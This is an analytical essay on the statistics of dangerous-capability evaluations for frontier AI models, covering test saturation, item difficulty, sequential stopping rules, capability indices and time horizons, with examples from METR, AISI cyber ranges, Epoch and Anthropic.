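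In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both give strong models more chances to fail, but having people complete very long tasks to establish their difficulty is expensive, and a program can't check the answers to open-ended ones.

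In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A task that every model fails separates them no better than one that every model passes, because P(1 − P) is near zero in both cases. Unlike the 38 software tasks, though, a task that every model fails sets an upper limit on what current models can do, at least with the effort the testers made.

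The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted item response models to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for these systems hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

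The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better for estimating how fast models are improving than for judging whether a particular model has passed, say, 40 hours, which is what a trigger decision requires.

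### The hardest simulated network

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, while the next best model averaged 16. Counting steps let AISI compare models that rarely or never finished.

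AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and a misconfiguration in the range gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

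GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The exact 95% intervals for their success rates on this network are 74% to 100% and 72% to 100%, so success rates don't show whether one model is better than the other. All the runs took place on one network, so Zero Energy counts as a single item for judging how the models would do against hardened networks in general.

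The result is still relevant to a trigger decision because the item is hard. One way to reach the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework is for a model to devise and carry out new strategies for cyberattacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is much closer to this than The Last Ones is. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold. This seems right, although the misconfiguration weakens the evidence somewhat.

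Other tests show that these models have not reached the highest level of hacking skill. Irregular, a company that specialises in testing models' hacking skills, describes FrontierCyber, its set of challenges on real software and hardware, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

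GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run on Zero Energy, but it solved none of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, so FrontierCyber can still measure progress beyond that model. The difficulty labels are a rough guide at best, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, perhaps by chance.

### Cost and time

When every model succeeds, a tester can still compare how long each one takes and how much it spends. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, wants the next cybersecurity tests to measure both, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Slater said the public tests were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has an interest in making that claim, but the results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy suggest that new tests also saturate quickly.

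Both measures separate the models that solved Zero Energy:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Success in completed runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast. Its times varied a lot, and one run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. If that was the fastest of the 12, and if the logarithms of both models' times follow bell curves with the same spread, the 95% interval for the true ratio of the medians is about 1.4 to 5.4. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably faster, but the runs don't show by how much. The comparison also leaves out unfinished runs, so the medians are too low if slow runs were more likely to be cut short.

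Setting a time limit would bring the success rates back below the ceiling. On the same assumptions, with a limit of 15 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded about half the time and GPT-6 Astra about 5% of the time. AISI could then have told the models apart without building a new network. But real attackers have no such limit, so a model that doesn't finish within 15 hours may be just as dangerous as one that does.

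Research tasks with no pass mark avoid the ceiling in a similar way. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. A yes-or-no test of whether people could speed up the program at all might have shown no difference between the groups.

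Cost and time also depend on things other than the model's ability. If OpenAI halved its prices, the cost of breaking into Zero Energy would halve without any change in the model, and faster chips would shorten the time. Counting tokens or actions avoids both problems, though a company can train a model to use fewer tokens without making it able to attack anything new.

The larger difficulty for a trigger decision is that the thresholds rarely mention cost or time. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on whether a model can carry out an attack, so a model that can do it for $429 meets the definition as fully as one that can do it for $168. Neither sum would deter a criminal group. A developer could write a limit into the threshold, such as breaking into a hardened network for less than $1,000, and median costs would then be directly relevant to the decision. Both models' costs on Zero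 Energy would be well under that limit.

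## Designing a test that is sharpest at the threshold

The invented test is most precise for models that solve about half its questions, and those may be far from the ability that worries the developer. A developer who builds a test for a trigger decision can choose the difficulty to suit the threshold:

1. Describe what a model exactly at the capability threshold could do.
2. Write items that such a model would solve about half the time.
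3. Add a smaller number of harder items as headroom, meaning room to measure models well past the threshold.
4. Pilot the items on existing models of different strengths.
5. Discard or repair items that don't separate strong models from weak ones.
6. Keep a checked reserve of items that no model has seen.

The first step takes more detail than the frameworks supply. A question writer can't tell from "significantly help" how hard to make a question. A description such as "can diagnose a failed lab procedure from a beginner's description as often as a technician with two years' experience" is specific enough to set the difficulty and for another expert to disagree with.

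### What the right difficulty is worth

If the threshold is at ability 3 on the item response scale, a hundred items of difficulty 3 measure a model at the threshold with a standard error of 0.20. A hundred items of difficulty 0 give a standard error of 0.47, and it would take about 550 of them to match the harder set.

The next table shows how the two models that score 80% and 70% on the invented test would do on easier and harder items, with 5% error rates throughout.

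| Items solved by the model at the threshold | Items solved by the weaker model | Items needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | about 615 |
| 80% | 70% | about 200 |
| 50% | 37% | about 150 |
| 20% | 13% | about 275 |

The writers only need to get the difficulty approximately right. If they miss by one unit, a model at the threshold solves 73% or 27% of the items instead of half, and each item loses about a fifth of its information. If they miss by three units, each item loses more than four fifths.

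Lucky guesses also reduce how much information each question provides. A four-option question carries at most about 60% as much information as one that a model can't guess. The Virology Capabilities Test mostly avoids this problem because it requires the exact set of correct statements, which a random guesser would pick at most about one time in 16.

### Headroom

If all 100 items sit at the threshold, the test will saturate a few models later. Moving some of them higher costs little precision where the decision is made:

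| Ability | Standard error, 100 items of difficulty 3 | Standard error, 70 items of difficulty 3, 20 of difficulty 5 and 10 of difficulty 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the threshold) | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Scoring a task on a continuous measure is another way to get headroom. In METR's Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, a more capable AI can keep improving its result. METR (2026) relied mainly on this task and on information from Anthropic to judge Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Five months earlier, METR had been unable to put any upper limit on Mythos 5's ability using its hardest software tasks.

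But the speedrun's headroom doesn't help with a trigger decision if the task measures the wrong ability. The speedrun gives a model constant, objective feedback, and METR suspects that much AI research doesn't. In METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reported in its system card, the model did impressively on the speedrun but performed below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgement. METR also thought it plausible that developers had trained models specifically for tasks like the speedrun.

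### The pilot and the reserve

A pilot shows whether the items are as hard as their writers intended and whether stronger models do better on them. The usual check is to correlate success on each item with the score on all the others. If strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, the answer key is probably wrong.

With only a few models, this check also rejects some good items. Suppose a developer pilots an item on five strong models, each with a 73% chance of solving it, and five weak ones, each with a 27% chance. The weak models will do at least as well as the strong ones about 10% of the time. Running each model several times reduces this problem, and it seems better to send a flagged item back to an expert than to delete it automatically.

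The pilot is little help in checking the headroom items, because an item that every model fails may be either very hard or broken. Humanity's Last Exam screened for questions that models failed, and this let in many broken ones. An expert who hasn't seen the answer key therefore has to solve the headroom items to check them.

Reserve items can replace items that leak, and they let a developer retest a model whose score is undecided. Retesting needs a rule because it can raise the chance that a model at the threshold is cleared. On the invented test, that chance is 3.4%. It rises to 6.5% if the developer gives every undecided model a second set of 100 items and clears it if the second score is low enough.

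### What licensing exams do

Exam boards have set pass marks for decades, and they too care mainly about one point on the scale. Many use the Angoff method, in which a panel of judges imagines a candidate who is only just competent. Each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each item correctly, and the average of all these estimates becomes the pass mark.

A developer could set a trigger line in the same way, by asking a panel to estimate how a model at the threshold would do on each item. The panel's disagreement gives the line's standard error. If ten judges' totals have a standard deviation of eight points, their average has a standard error of 2.5 points, and adding more items won't reduce it. The method is weaker for AI models than for nursing exams because nobody has seen a model exactly at the threshold, while the exam judges have worked with many barely competent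 nurses.

Boards also report classification accuracy, the share of candidates that an exam puts on the right side of the pass mark. This share can be high simply because most candidates are far from the mark. With 100 items and a single cut-off at 80, the invented test puts a model of 65% ability on the right side 99.9% of the time, but a model of 78% ability only about 63% of the time. Because a developer tests one model at a time, and models near the threshold are the hardest to classify, it should report the error rate at stated distances from the threshold instead of an average.

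### Adaptive tests

Some exams choose each question according to the candidate's earlier answers. The American licensing exam for nurses does this, and it can stop as soon as a 95% confidence interval for the candidate's ability is entirely above or below the pass mark.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies adaptive testing to language models answering medical questions. The program picks the first question at random, re-estimates the model's ability after each answer, and chooses the unused question that is most informative at that ability. It stops after a set number of questions, from 50 to 500, or once the standard error falls below a chosen value. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses the same kind of stopping rule and extends the method to items with continuous scores.

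The tester therefore chooses the standard error, which determines the number of items. If every item matches the model's ability perfectly, a standard error of 0.3 requires about 45 items and one of 0.2 requires 100. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues cut the number of items required by up to 90%.

A developer whose test is already built around the threshold shouldn't expect to save that much, because the test has few uninformative items to skip. In the simple item response model, a 90% saving is possible only if the average item on the original test carried a tenth of the maximum information, as an item does when a model solves it 97% of the time. Long general benchmarks may contain many such items. Larger savings are possible if some items separate models much better than others.

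Adaptive testing also has a different goal, which is to measure each model's ability precisely. It selects items to match that ability, so a weak model gets easy questions that show how weak it is. For a trigger decision, the developer needs to know only whether the model is below the threshold, and items at the threshold are best for that whatever the model's ability.

The program needs a bank of items whose difficulties have already been measured, and *Knowing When to Stop* points out that such a bank may not exist for safety-critical tasks. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) adds that giving different models different questions makes their results harder to compare and reproduce, and that the chosen questions may not represent the whole test. Choosing questions one round at a time also takes longer than running them all at once.

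### Stopping early

A developer can avoid most of these problems by using the same pool of items for every model and varying only how many each model answers. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this during the Second World War.

A fixed test needs 200 items to tell 80% accuracy from 70% with 5% error rates. The tester can instead draw items in random order and keep a running total. A correct answer adds ln(0.80/0.70) = 0.134 and a wrong one adds ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.405, so one wrong answer cancels about three right ones. The test stops when the total reaches ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.94. The developer rules the model out at −2.94 and treats it as not ruled out at +2.94.

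The average number of items is roughly the amount the total has to change divided by its average change per item. For a model at 90%, the total rises by an average of 0.9 × 0.134 − 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.080 per item, so the test takes about 37 items (2.94/0.080).

| True ability | Average items, Wald's test | Items, fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 200 |
| 70% | 94 | 200 |
| 75% | 160 | 200 |
| 80% | 103 | 200 |
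| 90% | 37 | 200 |

Matching the items' difficulty more closely to the threshold helps here too. If a model at the threshold solves half the items instead of 80%, and the gap in ability is the same, the average for that model falls from 103 to about 74.

These figures assume that the items are independent and drawn at random, and that their answer keys are correct. If the easy items come first, almost any model will look dangerous early on. Questions that come in groups should be counted by group. The averages are also slightly too low, because the total usually overshoots the limit on the last item. Reaching +2.94 shows only that the results fit 80% better than 70%. To rule the model in, the developer would need a second comparison, say between 80% and 90%.

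Some runs will be much longer than these averages, since Wald's test has no maximum length. A developer with only 200 items can stop there and, if the test is still undecided, treat the model as not cleared. This never raises the chance of clearing a dangerous model, but it leaves some harmless ones uncleared.

An ordinary confidence interval does not give the same protection if the tester keeps checking it and stops when it gives a clear answer. A 95% interval checked at ten equally spaced points will miss the true value at least once about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes a Bayesian rule for deciding during an evaluation when to stop, and the rule does not require measured item difficulties.

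Wald's test doesn't save the experts much time, because they still have to write all 200 items in case the model is near the threshold. It does save computing on day-long agent tasks and work for human graders. Perhaps more usefully, it leaves some items that no model has seen, which can go back into the reserve.

### More items, better items or harder items

Suppose a developer has 100 items that are too easy. Ten have wrong answer keys, which the developer doesn't know. A model at the threshold solves 88% of the items with correct keys and never matches the wrong ones. The developer has 100 expert-days to spend. Writing another easy item takes one day, writing an item at the threshold takes two, and checking an existing item takes one. The table gives the resulting errors, in units of ability, for a model at the threshold.

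| Use of the 100 days | Bias | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original test) | −0.66 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 100 more items of the old kind | −0.66 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Check all 100 items and repair the faulty ones | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A new test of 50 harder items, 10% with wrong keys | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| A new test of 50 harder items, 20% with wrong keys | −0.41 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

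Doubling the number of items barely reduces the error, because most of it comes from wrong answer keys. Wrong keys also bias the result in the dangerous direction, making the model look weaker than it is. The same rate of wrong keys distorts the ability estimate less on the harder test, because losing a few marks changes the estimate much less near a score of 50% than near 90%. But hard questions tend to have more wrong keys, which removes much of that advantage.

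Checking should therefore come first here. With another 100 days after that, the developer could add either 50 checked items of the old kind, which would give a standard error of 0.25, or 33 checked items at the threshold, which would give 0.23. The difference is small, but the harder items also give the test some headroom. If a checked hard item took more than 2.4 times as long to produce as a checked easy one, adding easy items would give more precision.

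### Today's frontier or tomorrow's danger

A developer with several thresholds has to divide its effort between tests near what models can do now and tests for dangerous capabilities they don't yet have. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this choice.

They put dangers on a single scale, y, and describe the testing effort at each level by a sensitivity r(y). A system at danger level y can pass tests up to that level and automatically fails all the harder ones. The tester's estimate is the highest level at which any test detects the danger, so it is a lower limit on the true level. The chance of having detected that a system is past a threshold y* is

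1 − exp(−A)

where A is the area under r between y* and the system's true level.

In the paper's illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With steady testing at every level, the tester has just under a 10% chance of never noticing the crossing, even at the lower of two levels of effort. If the sensitivity r drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. (The results fit a sensitivity of 0.5 below level 6, which makes the area above the threshold 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is 41%.) Quadrupling the effort below level 6 still leaves a chance of about 10%. If the threshold is above the point where testing drops off, the tester misses the crossing more than 80% of the time at either level of effort.

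The opposite mistake is to test only far above the threshold. The tester then can't judge well how dangerous models are until they are well past the threshold, and detects the crossing later. Bova and colleagues advise balancing tests near the current frontier, which track progress, with more severe tests, which limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

The formula also suggests where to put the severe tests. Tests below the threshold add nothing to A, because passing them doesn't show that a system has crossed it. Suppose a developer has the resources for a total area of 3 above the threshold. If it puts the whole area between levels 5 and 6, it has a 95% chance of catching a system by level 6. If it spreads the area evenly from 5 to 10, the chance by level 6 is only 45%.

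These numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues accept that the sensitivity is hard to measure, and they ignore false alarms. They also suggest that a given effort could yield about the same sensitivity at any level, which seems optimistic when severe tests need rarer experts. One of the barriers they list is easier to address. A company under deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false alarm and then write new tests to justify the dismissal. This is harder to do if the company has fixed the rule for using its reserve beforehand.

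### Anthropic's RNA task

Anthropic changed one of its tests for the CB-2 threshold because the old measures no longer separated its recent models well. In Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task, the model gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Each model makes eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens.

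| | Old measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | correlation with the true scores over all test sequences | the same, for the top 5% of sequences |
| Design | score of the best design | median score of all the designs |

Anthropic reports that the new measures distinguish recent models better. One likely reason is that the best of many designs is close to a ceiling. If one design in ten is excellent and a model submits 50, it has a 99.5% chance of including an excellent one. A model twice as likely to produce an excellent design can hardly improve on that, but the median still has room to rise.

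However, Anthropic still bases its benchmark lines on the old measures and uses the new ones only for "qualitative insights". A model passes the first line if its average exceeds the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the second if its average exceeds the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first line on both prediction and design.

There is a good reason not to move the line to the median. The lines come from people whom Dyno judged and rewarded on the old measures. Someone trying to produce one excellent sequence may submit several that are unlikely to succeed, which lowers their median. A line at the median would therefore compare models with people who had been aiming at something else. But keeping the old lines means that only the less sharp measures have one.

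A developer in this position could test a new group of people under the new rules, but that is slow. A cheaper option is to take earlier models that have scores on both measures and find the new score that corresponds to the old line. The developer would have to set that score before testing the next model. Either way, the human sample limits how precisely the old line can be placed. With 57 participants, the sample's 75th percentile could plausibly be anywhere from the 64th to the 86th percentile of the people Dyno recruits from.

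Anthropic also ran a version that gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than in the basic version. Conditions like these can add headroom without new items, but the human scores no longer apply.

### CoBench

Anthropic's CoBench comes closer to the design steps above, because Anthropic has estimated the score of a model at the threshold. The test gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date. The model has to find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the cause they found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and potentially much more.

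In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on what appears to be this test, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. At 5% error rates, ruling out 85% takes only about 40 independent problems for a model at 63%, but about 620 for a model at 80%.

The 85% line makes CoBench a rule-out test. A model that scores 70% on a large enough set lacks some ability that a replacement for the staff would have. A score of 90% would show much less, since finding the causes of known problems is only part of a researcher's job.

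The problems are also somewhat easy for testing a model at the threshold. An item carries about half as much information at an 85% success rate as it would at 50%, so CoBench measures current models more precisely than it would measure one at the threshold. Anthropic can't easily fix this by choosing harder problems of the same kind, because its engineers solved all of them.

The attainable maximum matters even more. It may be below 100%, because some recorded causes may be incomplete or the grader may reject correct explanations that differ from them. If the maximum is 90%, a model would need to solve 94% of the sound problems to reach the 85% line, and if it is below 85%, no model could reach the line. Anthropic could check the maximum by giving a sample of the problems to engineers who hadn't worked on them.

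Small differences on the test don't seem to mean much. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests this may be because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations on the same token budget, but doesn't think this had a large effect on the score. An effect of a few points wouldn't matter to a decision while the best score is more than 20 points below the threshold.

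### If nobody can write the questions

For some thresholds, a model at the threshold would score 50% only on items too hard for most experts. It may be impossible to find anyone who can write such items, let alone check them.

This problem is more serious for CB-2 than for CB-1. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic training, so a working specialist can write items at the right level. CB-2 concerns whether a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Only those specialists could write the items from their own knowledge, and they have little time for it.

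Sometimes an experiment can supply the answer instead. Nobody at Dyno had to know how to predict the RNA scores, because a laboratory had measured them. Similarly, a program can check whether a cyberattack worked even if nobody on the testing team could have carried it out. A developer can also use unpublished results or problems that took a team months to solve. These methods don't help much with testing research judgement, such as choosing which experiment is worth doing. Anthropic cited research judgement as one of the model's main weaknesses when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

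### If models find different things hard

Experts may also misjudge what is hard for a model. Fithian's analysis suggests that, for tasks that take people up to half an hour, completion time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI systems. A writer who lengthens questions to make them harder may therefore miss the intended difficulty.

One remedy is to take the difficulties from the pilot and ask experts only whether the items are relevant. That works for items within reach of existing models. Somebody still has to judge where a model at the threshold would be on the scale, because the threshold describes real-world help and there may be no existing model at that level.

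The developer can guard against misjudging where the threshold lies by using items of varied difficulty. If it spreads 100 items evenly from three units of difficulty below its best guess to three units above, the standard error at the threshold is 0.26 when the guess is right, compared with 0.20 if every item has the guessed difficulty. When the guess is wrong by three units, the standard error is 0.35 for the spread-out test and 0.47 for the concentrated one. Spreading the items looks like the better choice for a first test in a new domain. The developer can concentrate them later, once several models have taken the test and experts have a clearer idea of which scores correspond to dangerous help.

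## Combining many tests on one scale of capability

Writing one test with items at every level of difficulty takes a lot of work, but developers already have dozens of tests that cover different parts of the range. If some models have taken more than one of these tests, the item response formula can put all the tests and models on one scale. When models saturate an easy test, developers can switch to a harder one and still compare the new scores with the old.

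Suppose one 100-item test has difficulty 0 and another has an unknown difficulty. An older model scores 88 on the first test, so its ability is 2. It scores 12 on the second, which puts it two units below that test's difficulty, so the second test has difficulty 4. A newer model scores 99 on the easy test, which gives little information about its ability. It scores 73 on the hard test, which puts it one unit above that test's difficulty, at ability 5.

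Linking the tests adds error. The older model's ability has a standard error of 0.31 on each test, so the estimated distance between the tests has a standard error of 0.44. With ten linking models of similar ability, that standard error would be 0.14. The linking error affects a trigger decision if the developer set the trigger line on the old test and measured the new model on the new one, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two models that took the same hard test.

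### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works with each benchmark's overall score instead of individual items. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The calculation has five steps:

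1. Collect benchmark scores, and keep only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.
2. Replace any score below 0.1% or above 99.9% with that limit, because the fit can't handle exact zeros and ones.
3. Estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian model.
4. Shift and stretch the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.
5. Report each model's average estimate and a 90% credible interval, which contains the true value with 90% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

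Epoch's example compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope α is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Epoch assumes scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). Dividing this by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), gives the error in capability from one benchmark. The table uses σ = 0.1, the middle of Epoch's starting assumption.

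| Model's capability | Expected ARC-AGI score | Error from ARC-AGI alone | Expected WeirdML score | Error from WeirdML alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 1.9 points | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 160 | 96% | 4.6 points | 76% | 5.9 points |
| 174 | 99.8% | 19 points | 91% | 8.6 points |

The steep benchmark is much more precise than the other near its own difficulty, but much less precise far above it. The strongest public models are now at the level shown in the last row. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Neither benchmark gives much information about such a model, so its position depends on harder ones.

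Saturated benchmarks can still distort the estimate. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the second step. Under the formulas with σ = 0.1, raising the upper limit from 99.9% to 99.99% makes a perfect score about nine times stronger as evidence for an expected score of 99% over one of 95%, even though the limit is arbitrary and the model's answers are the same.

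Wrong answer keys can make the estimate of a model's capability too low, because the formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100% on every benchmark. If a tenth of the keys were wrong on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a perfect model would score 90%, and the formula would place it at 156 based on that benchmark alone.

Epoch fixes the positions of the two anchor models, so they have no error bars. Any error in the estimated distance between them therefore stretches or shrinks the rest of the scale. If that estimate were off by 10%, a model at 174 would move by about four points.

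Epoch used a different statistical method until November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. Direct comparisons are especially useful here because the errors in two models' scores can be correlated, so their separate intervals aren't enough to work out the probability that one model is more capable than the other.

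### Anthropic's version

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method to build the AECI, an internal index based on Anthropic's own benchmark results. Anthropic warns that only a few evaluations and models link its internal scores to the external ones, so AECI values aren't comparable with Epoch's. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is on a different scale from the September 2026 values below, which Anthropic published with Mythos 5.1. The last column gives the n that Anthropic reports with each value, presumably the number of benchmarks.

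| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Distance to lower end | Distance to upper end | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 | 3.78 | 7.02 | 46 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 | 3.38 | 6.38 | 64 |
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 | 3.16 | 6.00 | 97 |

All three intervals contain the range from 158.20 to 165.46, which is two thirds of the widest interval and nearly four fifths of the narrowest. Each model's estimate also lies inside the other two models' intervals.

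That doesn't quite prove that the models are indistinguishable. If dropping a benchmark raises or lowers all three together, the differences between them are more certain than their separate positions. Assuming roughly bell-shaped errors, the standard errors are about 2.8 for Mythos 5.1 and 2.3 for Mythos 5. If the correlation between those errors is 0.5, the gap of 2.5 points is about one standard error of the difference, which is very weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is ahead. If the correlation is 0.9, the gap is about two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence. Anthropic could settle this by publishing an interval for the difference.

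The intervals extend nearly twice as far up as down, possibly because there are too few hard tests. In April, Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks had a difficulty below Claude Mythos Preview's ability, and it attributed that model's wide interval to the lack of harder ones. It did not explain why the intervals extend further up, but the reason may be that equal changes in score near the ceiling correspond to unequal changes in ability. On the item response scale, a fall from 95% to 93% lowers the estimate by 0.36 units, while a rise from 95% to 97% raises it by 0.53.

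Mythos 5 offers some support for this, because it has more than twice as many results as Mythos 5.1 but an interval only 15% narrower. You would expect that if many of the extra benchmarks were too easy to be informative. However, errors in stretching the scale could also lengthen the upper arms of the intervals, and would affect all three models in similar proportions, which fits the table too. If the shortage explanation is right, weaker models in the middle of the benchmarks' range should have nearly symmetrical intervals.

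### Are the intervals wide enough?

Anthropic made these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. The intervals show how much the index depends on particular benchmarks, but they probably understate how much it would change with a new set of similar ones.

The reason is easiest to see for a simple average. If n benchmark scores have variance s², their average has a squared standard error of s²/n. The average of a random subset of m benchmarks differs from the average of all n with variance

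(s²/m)(1 − m/n)

With m = 0.8n, this is a quarter of s²/n, so the spread across subsets is half the standard error. The subsets overlap too heavily to differ as much as independent samples would. Statisticians call this method the delete-d jackknife and correct for the overlap, which for 80% subsets means doubling the spread.

Anthropic's descriptions of its error bars mention no such correction. If Anthropic made none, doubling the error bar on each side would widen Mythos 5.1's interval to about 154–176. The factor of two is only a rough guide, because the index isn't a simple average and a few hard benchmarks may have a large influence on it. But someone who reads the published interval as an ordinary 95% confidence interval is probably too confident.

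The number of refits matters less. With 100 refits, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results, so another 100 could easily move an end by about a point. This is easy to fix by running more refits.

Neither correction would fix a biased choice of benchmarks, because every subset comes from the same list. In April, Anthropic called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty and wrote that another reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. Anthropic also reruns the whole fit when it adds models, which shifts old values slightly, so a threshold set on the index would need recalculating. A threshold set in METR's hours also needs recalculating when the task suite changes.

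### Time horizons

METR's time horizon also puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, but it measures them in a unit people understand, the time they take human experts. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure after finding that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model can do it.

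Estimates of a model's time horizon become imprecise when a suite has few long tasks. Suppose a suite's ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, and quadrupling a model's time horizon triples its odds of completing any given task.

| Time horizon | Expected successes on ten 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.5 |
| 16 hours | 5.0 |
| 64 hours | 7.5 |
| 256 hours | 9.0 |
| 1,024 hours | 9.6 |

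Raising a model's horizon from 4 hours to 16 adds 2.5 expected successes, but raising it from 256 to 1,024 adds only about half of one. If a model completes eight of the ten tasks, the best estimate of its horizon is about 92 hours, and the exact 90% interval runs from about 15 hours to nearly 1,000. If it completes all ten, the interval has no upper limit. In its actual estimates, METR also uses shorter tasks and has to estimate how fast success falls with task length, but its intervals are lopsided in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66.

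METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model should complete four times out of five. In the example, the model with a 92-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of 16 hours, which is still within the range of the tasks. The 80% figure needs less extrapolation, and a developer whose threshold requires reliable performance should probably use it anyway.

Adding long tasks directly improves precision. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring about the intervals, except at the longest horizons, where they were so wide that new estimates were likely to fall inside them anyway.

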